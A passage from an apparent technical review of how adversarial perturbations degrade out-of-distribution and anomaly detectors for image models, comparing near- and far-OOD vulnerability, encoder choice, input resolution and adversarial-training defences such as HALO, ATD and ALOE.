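One of the seven, the outlier-exposure model, was trained on clean outlier images and has no defence against attacks. The attack lowered its AUROC from between 90.63% and 99.97% to 5.12% on Textures and below 0.5% on the other five sets. The largest fall was on SVHN and the smallest on CIFAR-100, but only because CIFAR-100 had the lowest clean AUROC. At this budget, the attack is too strong to show which inputs are more vulnerable in an undefended model.

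HALO, the paper's own robust detector, gives more informative results. FPR95 is an error rate, so an increase means that the detector got worse.

| OOD images | AUROC before | AUROC after | Fall | FPR95 before | FPR95 after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (near) | 83.44% | 67.51% | 15.93 | 57.33% | 73.22% | 15.89 |
| TinyImageNet (near) | 90.68% | 76.70% | 13.98 | 37.27% | 59.50% | 22.23 |
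| SVHN (far) | 94.59% | 82.33% | 12.26 | 18.81% | 43.31% | 24.50 |
| Textures (far) | 96.06% | 87.44% | 8.62 | 16.36% | 36.99% | 20.63 |
| Places365 (far) | 89.65% | 74.58% | 15.07 | 41.99% | 62.11% | 20.12 |
| MNIST (far) | 92.33% | 89.02% | 3.31 | 43.04% | 52.29% | 9.25 |

HALO's AUROC results fit the common view. CIFAR-100 has the lowest AUROC after the attack and the largest fall. Averages over three training runs give almost the same order of the six sets, so the ranking isn't due to chance in one run. But the near and far groups overlap. Places365, a far-OOD set of scenes, does worse than the near-OOD set TinyImageNet by both measures.

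The answer is different when measured by FPR95. CIFAR-100 still has the highest error rate after the attack, but SVHN has the largest increase and CIFAR-100 the second-smallest. The attack may well have moved the SVHN scores further than the CIFAR-100 scores. Under the bell-curve model from earlier, the AUROCs imply that the gap between ID and OOD scores shrank by 0.96 standard deviations for SVHN and 0.73 for CIFAR-100. The SVHN scores started further from the ID scores, where the same shift lowers AUROC by fewer points.

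The other robust detectors don't show the same pattern as HALO. ATOM, which defends only against attacks on OOD images, had its lowest AUROC under attack on CIFAR-100 (49.76%) but its largest fall on SVHN, from 98.89% to 51.34%. The table below covers the five detectors with some robustness to attacks on both ID and OOD images. TRADES trains a classifier to resist attacks without showing it any outliers, and OSAD adds layers meant to filter out adversarial noise. The paper also tested the five with CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet as ID datasets.

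| ID data | Budget | Lowest AUROC after the attack | Largest fall in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | CIFAR-100 for ALOE, OSAD, ATD and HALO; MNIST for TRADES | CIFAR-100 for HALO; SVHN for ATD; Places365 for TRADES, ALOE and OSAD |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | CIFAR-10 for ALOE, ATD and HALO; Textures for TRADES and OSAD | SVHN for all five |
| TinyImageNet | 2/255 | CIFAR-10 for TRADES, ATD and HALO; CIFAR-100 for ALOE and OSAD | SVHN for HALO; Places365 for the other four |

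If the two CIFAR sets count as near-OOD for TinyImageNet, the lowest AUROC is on a near set in 12 of the 15 cases, but the largest fall in AUROC is on a far set in 14 of them. Whether near or far inputs seem more vulnerable therefore depends on which of these two measures is used.

In 10 of the 15 cases, the set with the lowest AUROC after the attack also had the lowest before it. For TRADES, MNIST has the lowest AUROC after the attack because the model could barely distinguish it from CIFAR-10 even on clean images, with an AUROC of 51.55%. This model's scores therefore don't place MNIST far from CIFAR-10, although it is far-OOD by any definition based on content.

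The pattern of falls in 14 out of 15 tests is weaker evidence than it looks, because each test has more far sets than near sets. The largest fall would be on a far set more than half the time by chance. The differences are also small. With CIFAR-100 as ID, SVHN's fall is 0.6 to 1.9 points larger than the next largest.

The result for CIFAR-100 as ID does hold up in a related experiment where Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained HALO on the first 25, 50, 75 or all 100 classes. Detection of SVHN fell further than detection of CIFAR-10 every time, though the smallest gap, with 25 classes, was only 0.35 points. Fort used the same datasets and found a difference in the same direction.

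Averaging over the sets in each group can change which group looks more vulnerable. With CIFAR-10 as ID, ATD's AUROC falls by an average of 18.7 points on the near sets and 14.2 on the far sets. But the far sets include MNIST, where it falls by only 0.2 points, from 99.57% to 99.37%. Without MNIST, the average drop on the far sets is 18.8 points, almost the same as on the near sets.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues suspect that ATD's training makes it overfit to MNIST, a simple dataset. A tester should also check whether the attack on MNIST is working, because a flat score would produce the same result. The researchers left MNIST out of their CIFAR-100 experiments because the results varied too much between training runs.

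More training data can also change which test set shows the largest fall under attack. In the paper, HALO and ATD were retrained on CIFAR-10 with a slightly different network, more epochs and 500,000 extra images. HALO's largest fall moved from CIFAR-100, a near set, to Places365, a far set, while ATD's moved from SVHN, a far set, to CIFAR-100. The ranking is therefore not a general property of near-OOD inputs.

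### Stronger attacks on more datasets

The best evidence for the common view that near-OOD inputs are the most vulnerable comes from *RODEO*, which attacked both ID and OOD images using 1,000 steps of PGD and ten random starts. With CIFAR-10 as ID, the two near-OOD sets had the lowest AUROCs and the largest drops in AUROC for both RODEO's own detector and ATD.

| OOD images | RODEO before | RODEO after | ATD before | ATD after |
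|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (near) | 75.6% | 37.8% | 82.0% | 37.1% |
| TinyImageNet (near) | 85.1% | 46.3% | 88.0% | 46.1% |
| COIL-100 (objects) | 91.1% | 59.5% | 90.8% | 57.2% |
| Places365 | 96.2% | 70.2% | 92.5% | 59.8% |
| Birds | 97.8% | 76.0% | 93.6% | 68.1% |
| MNIST | 96.9% | 83.1% | 98.8% | 89.3% |
| Flowers | 99.5% | 88.7% | 99.7% | 92.8% |

The near sets fell by 38 to 45 points, while none of the others fell by more than 34, including two scene datasets left out of the table. The difference is clearer than any in the tests by Lyons Keenan and colleagues, which used a less thorough attack.

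But RODEO's nine OOD sets don't include SVHN, the far set that most often had the largest falls in performance elsewhere. When Lyons Keenan and colleagues attacked both ID and OOD images, ATD's performance fell by 49.0 points on SVHN and 45.2 on CIFAR-100. Omitting SVHN could therefore change whether near or far inputs appear more vulnerable.

Attacking both the ID and OOD images also makes OOD sets harder to compare. The attack raises the scores of the same ID images by the same amounts for every OOD set, but this shift lowers AUROC more for sets that start close to the ID data, as in the bell-curve example. A near set's AUROC can therefore drop more than a far set's even if its images are no easier to attack. To compare OOD sets, a tester should leave the ID images clean.

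RODEO's results for other detectors don't show such a clear pattern. An undefended Vision Transformer with RMD ended at 3.0% or less on all nine sets. A classifier with ordinary adversarial training did worst on Birds, at 13.8%, but fell furthest on LSUN, a dataset of scenes. ALOE did worst on CIFAR-100 and fell furthest on Places365.

There is less evidence for ImageNet-scale models. Gursoy and Mansard report clean results separately for near-OOD sets (SSB-Hard and NINCO) and far-OOD sets (iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O). But their attacks start from ID images, so the results don't show whether near-OOD or far-OOD images are easier to disguise as ID.

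The margin argument is about the smallest perturbation that each image needs, but none of these papers reports it. Fort could have estimated it from the point where each image's recorded score first drops below τ, but he used the scores only to calculate AUROC. Azizmalayeri and colleagues and Lyons Keenan and colleagues both plot AUROC against the perturbation budget, but they average over the OOD datasets, so the plots don't show whether near and far inputs differ.

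### A fair comparison of near and far inputs

Comparing near and far inputs properly requires testing several perturbation budgets and finding the minimum perturbation for each image. The table uses ten invented images to show why a single budget isn't enough. It gives the smallest budget, in units of 1/255, at which the detector accepts each image. A zero means the detector accepts the image without an attack.

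| Images | Smallest budget that gets each image accepted | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Five near-OOD images | 0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Five far-OOD images | 0.5, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.7 |

At a budget of 0.5/255, the detector accepts three near images and two far ones. At 1/255, it accepts four near images and all five far ones. At 2/255, it accepts all the images. A tester could therefore conclude that near inputs are more vulnerable, that far inputs are, or that there is no difference, depending on the budget. The full list of minimum budgets shows that the typical near image is easier to disguise than the typical far one, but one near image is harder to disguise than any far one.

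A test along these lines could work as follows:

1. Choose τ from clean ID images and use it for every OOD set. Leave the ID images clean throughout.
2. Include several near and several far sets. SVHN, Places365 and MNIST are all far-OOD for CIFAR-10, but they behave so differently under attack that no one of them can stand in for the rest.
3. Prepare all images in the same way. Differences in file compression or resizing could otherwise look like differences between near and far.
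4. Run the score attack at budgets such as 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8/255, with random restarts. For an undefended model, the smallest budgets matter most, because nearly every image may pass at the larger ones.
5. For each image, use a binary search to narrow down the smallest successful budget. Record images that pass without an attack as zero, and images that never pass as above the largest budget. Report medians, since a mean can't handle the images that never pass.
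6. Plot the share of images accepted against the budget for each set. Report AUROC at the same budgets, including its clean value.
7. Check the attack separately on near and far images. If it gets stuck in flat regions around far images, they will look robust when they aren't.
8. Repeat the test on several trained models. With 1,000 images in each set, the standard error of the difference between two acceptance rates is at most about 2.2 points, but this doesn't include the variation between training runs.

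The smallest budget at which an attack succeeds is an upper limit on the budget needed, since a better attack might succeed with less. This can bias the comparison if the attack works better on near-OOD images than on far-OOD images, or the reverse. Running more steps and restarts on the images that appear hardest to attack is a way to check for this with little extra compute.

To find out why one set is more vulnerable, a tester can compare near and far images that start with the same score. If near images need smaller perturbations overall but the difference disappears at equal scores, the margin explains the difference. If far images are easier to attack at equal scores, the score must fall faster around them, and their gradient norms should be larger. For MD, the tester should again compute these norms from the square root of the score.

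## How the encoder and input resolution change the result

Better encoders account for much of the progress in detecting clean OOD images, but published tests give little evidence that they also make the OOD score harder to attack. The tests are also hard to compare, because the resolution at which the attacker edits an image can change the result more than the choice of encoder does.

### Why transformers improved clean detection

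A convolutional network such as a ResNet slides small filters over the image, so each number in an early layer depends on a small neighbourhood of pixels. Later layers combine these neighbourhoods into larger ones. A Vision Transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Its attention layers can combine information from all the patches, starting with the first layer. In a name such as ViT-B/16, the letter after the hyphen is the model's size (small, base, large or huge) and the number is the patch width in pixels.

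In 2021, Fort and colleagues compared several encoders, all pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. The table gives clean AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the out-of-distribution dataset.

| Encoder | Type | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | MD | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT R50x1 | Convolutional | 87.01% | 81.71% | 81.15% |
| BiT R101x3 | Convolutional | 91.55% | 90.10% | 83.69% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 90.95% | 95.53% | 91.89% |
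| R50+ViT-B/16 | Hybrid | 91.71% | 96.23% | 92.08% |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | Neither | 90.40% | 95.31% | 90.22% |

The larger BiT network classified CIFAR-100 slightly better than ViT-B/16, yet its MD result was more than five points worse, so accuracy doesn't explain the difference. Attention doesn't fully explain it either, because MLP-Mixer has no attention layers and did about as well as ViT. Fort and colleagues took this as further evidence that pretraining helps ViT and MLP-Mixer more than it helps a ResNet.

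The kind of pretraining also affects the result. A ViT-B/16 pretrained without labels reached an MD AUROC of 88.78%. One pretrained with labels reached 93.05%, even after Fort and colleagues stopped its fine-tuning early to lower its accuracy to match the first model's.

MD works best when each class forms a compact cluster and new classes fall outside all the clusters. Fort and colleagues plotted the embeddings of a small ResNet trained only on CIFAR-100, and CIFAR-10's automobiles overlapped with CIFAR-100's sunflowers and turtles and had low distances. A pretrained transformer separated the three classes before fine-tuning, and after fine-tuning it also gave the automobiles high distances.

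But a small change in pixels can still move an image across a wide gap between clusters. The budget an attacker needs is roughly the image's margin divided by the gradient norm of the score. An encoder that spreads its classes further apart increases the margin, but it may do this by responding more strongly to small differences between images, which also increases the gradient norm. Clean AUROC depends only on the scores of unperturbed images, so it can improve a lot while the required budget stays the same.

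### Stronger encoders under attack

Fort's two encoders with 224 × 224 inputs, ViT-L/16 and the hybrid R50+ViT-L/32, were about equally vulnerable. At a budget of 1/255, MD lost about 42 points on each, and the results after the attack differed by 1.2 points, which is well within the sampling error for 128 images. The hybrid contains a large transformer, so this test doesn't show how a purely convolutional network would have done.

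A ViT's clean advantage disappeared under the much stronger attack in *RODEO*, 1,000 steps of PGD. With MSP as the score, the ViT had the highest clean AUROC of seven methods in both directions between the CIFAR datasets, 99.5% with CIFAR-10 as ID and 95.1% with CIFAR-100 as ID. The attack reduced both figures to 0.0%. ATD, which trains on attacked images, had lower clean AUROCs of 94.3% and 87.7%, but still reached 69.1% and 54.8% under attack.

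Larger encoders may even be easier to attack. In *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models*, Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023) attacked CLIP, a family of models that place images and text in one shared embedding space. Their ID→OOD attack moves an image's embedding as far as possible from its original position, measured by cosine similarity, so the attacker doesn't need to know the detector or the ID classes. The table gives the share of attacked ID images that the detector rejected, at a budget of 16/255 and a threshold that accepts 95% of clean ID images. The organisation LAION trained all three encoders.

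| Encoder | OxfordPets | Food101 | ImageNet-20 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 69.3% | 84.1% | 96.8% | 74.4% |
| ViT-L/14 | 96.5% | 96.7% | 97.9% | 80.6% |
| ViT-H/14 | 98.7% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 85.3% |

The attack worked better on the larger encoder in every task. The smallest encoder also has the coarsest patches, so size may not be the cause. With OpenAI's CLIP encoders, the largest was the most vulnerable in only three of the four tasks. An attack that followed the detection score might also produce a different order of vulnerability. Still, these results give no reason to expect that a larger CLIP model would protect the detector.

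Inkawhich and colleagues also tested DINOv2, which learns from images without labels or text, on images they had perturbed using two CLIP encoders. The detector rejected 79.2% of the attacked ID images with a logistic regression classifier on top of DINOv2, and 47.8% with a nearest-neighbour classifier. The images and encoder were the same, so the 31-point difference came from the classifier and its score, and a result for one detector that uses DINOv2 can't be assumed to apply to all of them.

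### CLIP without fine-tuning

CLIP can detect OOD images without any training on the ID data. It compares the image with two lists of words, one naming the ID classes and the other naming OOD classes. Writing c(x, w) for the similarity between image x and word w, and reversing the sign that Fort prints so that higher means more OOD, the score is:

s(x) = maxⱼ c(x, outⱼ) − maxᵢ c(x, inᵢ)

For example, a CIFAR-10 photograph of a cat might have a similarity of 0.27 with "cat", which is on the OOD list, and 0.25 with "leopard", the closest CIFAR-100 class. Its score is then 0.02.

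Knowing the names of the OOD classes makes detection much easier. On clean images, Fort and colleagues got an AUROC of 94.68% for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 with both lists of class names, but only 69.49% with the ID names alone. The detector in this test therefore uses information that MD and MSP don't have.

Fort's attack at 1/255 lowered the AUROC from 94.68% to below 10%, the worst result in his paper. At that AUROC, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images would also accept at least 89% of the attacked images.

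The score is easy to attack. As long as the two best-matching words stay the same, it is proportional to the dot product of the image embedding with the fixed difference between the two words' embeddings. The attacker has to turn the image embedding away from "cat" and towards "leopard", and the embeddings of those words are probably already close together. This attack needs only the word lists and the encoder, whereas attacking MD requires estimates of the class means and the covariance. Inkawhich and colleagues point out that a few organisations train most of the popular encoders and share them publicly, so an attacker can often guess which one a system uses.

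The result doesn't show that CLIP's encoder is weaker than a fine-tuned ViT, because the two tests differed in several ways. CLIP's encoder in the 2021 experiments was a ViT-B/32, smaller than the ViT-L/16 in Fort's other tests, and it wasn't fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. The tests also used different scores. To isolate the encoder, a tester could fit MD to CLIP's image embeddings and attack the resulting score.

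The 2021 paper reports a clean AUROC of 94.68% for a score that applies softmax to all the similarities and adds up the probabilities of the ID names. Fort's 2022 paper reports the same AUROC for a different score, the difference between two maxima. He may have carried the number over from the earlier paper, in which case the true starting point could be slightly different, but this hardly matters for a fall of more than 84 points.

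Inkawhich and colleagues got a similar result even though they started from images of random noise, which they optimised towards the name of an ID class for 500 steps. When they had the target's own encoder, the detector accepted every image, and the AUROC was 0.2% on OxfordPets and zero on ImageNet-20. When they attacked a different CLIP model without access to its gradients, the AUROC was 79.6% on OxfordPets and 71.6% on ImageNet-20, but the detector still accepted 69.4% and 82.6% of the noise images.

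### How resolution can hide a weakness

CIFAR images are 32 × 32 pixels, while Fort's main encoder takes 384 × 384, so each image must be enlarged by a factor of 12 in each direction. The attacker can edit the image before or after this step. Fort tried both with the same encoder and a budget of 1/255.

| Image that the attack changes | MD | RMD |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 97.98% | 97.11% |
| Original, 32 × 32 | 93.11% | 90.13% |
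| Enlarged, 384 × 384 | 41.33% | 71.84% |

The detector is the same in every row, and the rows differ only in how freely the attacker can change the image. The enlarged image has 384 × 384 × 3 = 442,368 adjustable values, 144 times as many as the original's 3,072. Fort nevertheless concludes that working with low-resolution images makes detection more robust.

If enlarging copied each pixel into a 12 × 12 block, changing one original value would change 144 enlarged values by the same amount. By the chain rule, the gradient for the original value would be the sum of the 144 gradients in its block. Fort's resizing function blends neighbouring pixels by default, which spreads the effect over a wider area, but away from the edges the weights still add up to 144.

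The gradients have mixed signs, so they partly cancel in the sum. Suppose a block contains four values, with gradients 5, −4, 3 and −2. An attacker who edits the enlarged image can move each value in whichever direction lowers the score, for a total drop of (5 + 4 + 3 + 2)ε = 14ε. An attacker who edits the original must move all four values together, which lowers the score by only (5 − 4 + 3 − 2)ε = 2ε.

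If 144 gradients have equal size and random signs, their sum averages about 9.6 times the size of one gradient in absolute value, compared with 144 times if all the signs agree. The low-resolution attack would then have about a fifteenth of the effect for the same ε. Real gradients at neighbouring pixels are unlikely to have completely random signs, so the reduction is probably smaller. A tester can measure the fraction of the effect that remains by dividing the L1 norm of the gradient at 32 × 32 by the L1 norm at 384 × 384.

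More steps or better tuning can't remove this disadvantage. If the image is enlarged by copying or ordinary blending, each new value is a weighted average of original values, so a change of at most ε before enlarging is still at most ε afterwards. An attacker who edits the enlarged image can reproduce any low-resolution attack within the same budget, so the best high-resolution attack is at least as strong.

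Fort's low-resolution results come from 32 images, while the 384 × 384 figures match those from his main test on 128 images. The 52-point gap for MD is far too large to be chance, and the 18-point gap for RMD probably is too. MD finishes three points ahead of RMD at 32 × 32, but 32 images are too few to establish that order. Either way, RMD's large advantage appears only when the attacker can edit the enlarged image.

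Resolution also doesn't fully explain the results. The 384 × 384 version of ViT-L/16 has 2.9 times as many input values as the 224 × 224 version, and MD ends lower on it, but RMD ends slightly higher. The two versions were fine-tuned separately, so other differences could also matter.

### Which attack a real adversary could deliver

The right resolution for a test is the one at which an attacker can hand over the image.

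If a service accepts images of any size and resizes them to 384 × 384, the attacker can upload a 384 × 384 file. Resizing leaves that file unchanged, so the high-resolution result applies. A larger upload gives the attacker at least as much control. For example, if the service shrinks a photograph by averaging blocks of 10 × 10 pixels, the attacker can change every pixel in a block by the same amount, and the averaged pixel will change by that amount too.

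The low-resolution result applies if the system only accepts small images and enlarges them itself, for example when they come from a low-resolution sensor whose output the attacker can alter. An attacker who could change the image after the system enlarges it would have access to the system's internals and might be able to change the score directly. Someone who can only place an object in front of a camera has less control than the attacker in either test, because the change must still work despite the effects of the lens, lighting and viewing angle.

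On CIFAR, the high-resolution attack also uses detail that a real CIFAR file can't contain. Each 16 × 16 patch of the enlarged image covers fewer than two original pixels, so clean enlarged images are smooth within a patch, but the attack can add fine patterns there. Photographs that are large to begin with normally contain fine detail, so a defender can't treat it as suspicious. An evaluation of a ViT on CIFAR should include results at both resolutions and identify which one an attacker could use.

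A system could limit attackers to the weaker attack by shrinking every upload to 32 × 32 before enlarging it again. This would remove most of the detail from ordinary photographs, though CIFAR images, which are already that size, would lose none.

Comparing L2 budgets across resolutions can be misleading in the same way. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so for the same change per pixel, it grows with the number of pixels. A change of 8/255 to every value gives an L2 norm of about 1.7 on a 32 × 32 image but 24 on a 448 × 448 one. An L2 budget of 0.25 is therefore about a seventh of that norm on the smaller image and a hundredth on the larger.

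### Attacks on DINOv2 anomaly detectors

An anomaly detector for factory inspection faces a particularly hard version of near-OOD detection, because a defective product looks almost exactly like a normal one. Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification in DINOv2-based Few-Shot Anomaly Detection*, attacked such a detector, AnomalyDINO, in October 2025. It works as follows:

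1. DINOv2 turns a few normal images into patch embeddings, and the detector stores them.
2. For each patch of a new image, the detector finds the cosine distance to the nearest stored embedding.
3. The image's score is the mean of the largest 1% of these distances.

Khan and Krawczyk used the small version of DINOv2, ViT-S, with images whose shorter side was 448 pixels. They attacked images from two inspection datasets, MVTec-AD and VisA, with a budget of 8/255. The table gives AUROCs averaged over three runs.

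| Stored normal images | MVTec-AD, clean | MVTec-AD, attacked | VisA, clean | VisA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.52% | 61.13% | 85.65% | 52.82% |
| 4 | 97.55% | 59.68% | 91.22% | 52.16% |
| 16 | 98.29% | 61.06% | 93.76% | 52.43% |

Storing more normal images improved clean detection but made almost no difference under attack.

Khan and Krawczyk attacked a substitute classifier instead of the detector's score because, they write, the nearest-neighbour search rules out direct gradients. They trained this linear classifier to label each patch as normal or defective, took one FGSM step to raise its loss, and fed the result to the real detector. They list both the single step and the substitute classifier as limitations.

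A direct score attack is possible, though. For a patch embedding z whose nearest stored embedding is m, the distance is

1 − (z · m) / (‖z‖‖m‖)

The stored embedding doesn't change during the attack, so automatic differentiation can compute the gradient of this distance with respect to the pixels. The code only has to find the nearest embedding again at every step, as it does with the nearest class for MD. Since a single step on a substitute loss brings the AUROC close to 50%, a multi-step attack on the score could well take it far lower.

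Averaging only the largest 1% of patch distances probably makes it easier to get a normal product rejected than to hide a defect. A square 448-pixel image has 1,024 patches, so the score depends on about ten of them, and an attacker can raise it by raising the distances of only about ten patches. Hiding a defect requires lowering all the high distances, because once the ten largest fall, the next largest count toward the score. An attack that follows the exact score gets a direct signal from only about ten patches at a time, so lowering the mean distance of every suspicious patch may work better.

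In the appendix to *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2026), Khan and Krawczyk compared three sizes of DINOv2. They ran 20 steps of PGD at 8/255 on MVTec-AD, with four stored images and a defence that shifts the image by a random number of pixels and uses a trained network to clean the embeddings.

| Encoder | Parameters | AUROC under attack |
|---|---|---|
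| ViT-S/14 | 22 million | 76.2% |
| ViT-B/14 | 86 million | 68.0% |
| ViT-L/14 | 304 million | 69.8% |

The smallest encoder did best. Khan and Krawczyk suggest that small changes to the input move the embedding further in larger encoders. The defence could be responsible instead, because they scaled its width to each encoder but kept its other settings the same. A test without the defence would help separate the two explanations.

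The type of product affected the AUROC under attack far more than the size of the encoder did. With ViT-S and one stored image, the AUROC was 99.71% for leather and 26.95% for screws. A tester therefore needs to use the same images to compare two encoders.

The appendix also illustrates the problem with L2 budgets. Under an L2 attack with a budget of 64/255, or about 0.25, the defended detector kept an AUROC of 93.6%, compared with 76.2% under the usual L∞ attack. If both budgets are in pixel units, the L∞ attack could make a change about 97 times as large in L2 terms, which is probably the main reason for the difference. Khan and Krawczyk instead attribute it to the way an L2 limit spreads the change across the image.

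### What robustness to other attacks leaves open

Many studies of encoder robustness measure classification accuracy, which doesn't show what happens to the OOD score. Fort and colleagues cite two from 2021 that found transformers more robust to adversarial perturbations. A year later, Fort's attack on the score still lowered MD on a large transformer to below 50%. Convolutional encoders can also fail under loss attacks. In *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026), ten steps of PGD at 1/255 cut the ImageNet accuracy of a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 encoder from 61.5% to 0.0%.

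Results for the same encoder can also conflict. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) tested detectors of AI-generated images that use frozen encoders. The DINOv2 detector was the most robust, with an attack success rate that never exceeded 0.62, which the paper attributes to the stability of DINOv2's embeddings. Khan and Krawczyk, however, found that one weak attack step brought a DINOv2 anomaly detector close to chance. The two detectors do different jobs with different scores, so both results can be correct. In the tests on AI-generated images, attacking the encoder's output features was much less effective than attacking a trained linear layer on top of them. An attack on the encoder alone may therefore have little effect only because its objective was poorly chosen.

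Resistance to ordinary noise is no better as evidence, because the effects of random changes mostly cancel out. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that CLIP-type detectors cope well with common image noise but are very sensitive to the wording of their prompts. Two tests of the same CLIP encoder can therefore give different results because their word lists differ, so a tester should keep the prompts the same when comparing encoders.

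Which encoder looks weakest can also depend on the detector. When Gursoy and Mansard tested detectors on images made to attack only the classifier, several did little better than guessing on at least one of four networks, but different detectors failed on different networks.

No published study of score attacks seems to compare a convolutional network with an otherwise well-matched transformer. BiT R101x3 and ViT-B/16 would be a sensible pair because both were pretrained on ImageNet-21k and their CIFAR-100 accuracies are within a point of each other. A tester could fit MD to both, attack the same 32 × 32 files, and then repeat the attack on images enlarged to the same size for both models. Because the transformer starts with the higher clean AUROC, the comparison should use the smallest budget that gets each image accepted and include pairs of images with similar margins relative to the spread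 of ID scores.

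## Judging whether a defence has worked

Since no encoder reliably protects the score, researchers have tried to harden the detector itself. Some train the network on attacked images, others change how a trained network computes its score, and a few prove a limit on what any attack can achieve. The AUROC a paper reports under attack depends as much on the attack as on the defence, so a reader needs to know which objective each attack optimised before comparing two defences.

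### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training attacks each image and trains the network on the attacked version. Detectors are usually also trained on outliers, which are images from outside the ID classes. Outlier exposure, the simplest such method, trains the network to give every class the same probability on an outlier, without attacking any images.

ALOE, the defence in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, attacks both kinds of image. For an ID image x with label y and an outlier x′, it minimises

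max_δ CE(f(x + δ), y) + λ · max_δ CE(f(x′ + δ), U)

where f is the softmax output, CE is the cross-entropy, U is the uniform distribution and λ is a weight. The first term contains a loss attack on the ID image, and the second contains a score attack on the outlier.

ATOM gives the classifier one extra class for outliers and uses the probability of that class as the OOD score. It attacks some of the outliers but none of the ID images. ATD, from Azizmalayeri and colleagues, adds a discriminator network on top of an already robust classifier. The discriminator learns to separate the embeddings of ID images from those of outliers, and a generator network supplies extra outliers during training.

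HALO, from Lyons Keenan and colleagues, has separate terms for clean performance and for robustness:

- ID image: CE(f(x), y) + β · max_δ KL(f(x), f(x + δ)) + γ · CE(f(x̃), ỹ)
- Outlier: KL(f(x′), U) + β · max_δ KL(f(x′), f(x′ + δ))

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero if they are the same. The first term in each line trains the model to give the correct label for a clean ID image and equal probabilities for a clean outlier. The β terms penalise any change an attack makes to the output. A further weight, η, sets how much the outlier line counts.

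The γ term uses a helper image from earlier work on classifiers. Adversarial training tends to make a network keep the same prediction under perturbations well beyond the budget, which lowers accuracy. The helper image x̃ has twice the perturbation, x + 2δ, and its label ỹ is whatever an ordinary network predicts for x + δ. This trains the network to allow its prediction to change outside the budget. In a comparison at similar classification accuracy under attack, the helper raised HALO's average clean AUROC from 90.21% to 92.04%, and its AUROC under OOD→ID attacks from 77.88% to 80.17%.

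### A toy test of which images to attack

Lyons Keenan and colleagues used a two-dimensional problem to show why HALO attacks both ID images and outliers. Each of two classes fills a 3-by-3 square, outliers fill two more squares, and an attacker can move a point by up to 1.5 in each coordinate. The groups don't overlap even after such moves, so a perfect detector is possible. They trained four small networks, all with clean outliers, and set the detector to accept points whose top probability was above 0.9.

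| Images attacked in training | Classifier under attack | Attacked ID points | Attacked outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Some errors | Some rejected | Some accepted |
| ID | Correct | Accepted | Some accepted |
| Outliers | Some errors | Some rejected | Rejected |
| Both | Correct | Accepted | Rejected |

The coordinates explain the second row. One class starts at a horizontal position of 0, so training on attacked ID points trains the network to stay confident out to −1.5. The nearest outliers start at −4, and an attack can move them to −2.5. The training does not constrain the network's confidence between −1.5 and −4, so attacked outliers can land where it is still confident.

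The separation is less clear on real images. TRADES uses no outliers in training, yet it still gives OOD images considerable protection on CIFAR-10. The table shows averages over six OOD sets, calculated from the results of Lyons Keenan and colleagues at a budget of 8/255.

| Method | Images attacked in training | Clean | OOD→ID | ID→OOD | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | None | 96.6% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
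| ATOM | Outliers | 96.7% | 64.6% | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| TRADES | ID | 72.0% | 60.5% | 57.6% | 46.1% |
| ALOE | Both | 76.5% | 59.0% | 53.1% | 35.9% |
| ATD | Both | 88.0% | 72.3% | 66.1% | 48.9% |
| HALO | Both | 91.1% | 79.6% | 77.8% | 61.8% |

As in the toy example, training against one attack doesn't guarantee protection from another, and ATOM is the clearest case. But TRADES does slightly better than ALOE under every attack, even though ALOE trains on attacked outliers. ATD's averages are also raised a lot by MNIST, which it seems to overfit. Without MNIST, its AUROC when both kinds of image are attacked is 39.6%, below the 48.6% of TRADES.

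### What robustness costs

HALO's clean AUROC is about five points lower than that of outlier exposure, and ALOE's is twenty points lower. HALO's classifier is also less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, labelling 84.22% correctly compared with about 95% for an ordinary ResNet-18. It labels 47.55% of attacked images correctly.

The effect of adversarial training may depend on the perturbation budget used. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* reports that ALOE keeps almost the same classification accuracy and improves AUROC under attack by up to 58.4 points on CIFAR-10, but its main comparison uses a budget of only 1/255. In the comparison by Lyons Keenan and colleagues, which uses 8/255 for both training and testing, ALOE does worse than guessing if the attacker changes both ID and OOD images.

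Every method performs worse when the ID data is harder. With CIFAR-100 as ID, HALO's average AUROC is 77.6% on clean images, 52.3% under OOD→ID attacks and 30.3% under both attacks together. No method in the comparison reaches 50% on any dataset under both attacks. Lyons Keenan and colleagues point out that a detector that rejects every image would do better than all of them, with a score of 50%.

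These results are more informative than most because the attacks were adapted to the detectors. The attack on ATOM lowers the probability of the extra class, and the attack on ATD targets the discriminator's output. HALO was also tested for misleading gradients, using images perturbed to fool ATD. With CIFAR-100 images as OOD, HALO's AUROC was 78.34% on images perturbed against ATD and 67.93% on images perturbed against HALO itself. If HALO's gradients were hiding a weakness, the images perturbed against ATD might have lowered its AUROC more than the direct attack did.

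### ODIN and PRO use the attacker's own step

Adversarial training requires a new network, so some researchers try to improve the score of an existing one. ODIN and PRO both perturb every image before scoring it, and each uses a step that an attacker would also use.

ODIN lowers the OOD score s with one small step of size η and then scores the result:

x̃ = x − η · sign(∇ₓ s(x))

This is a single step of the OOD→ID attack. PRO, from Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, goes the other way and can take several steps:

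xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η · sign(∇ₓ s(xₜ))

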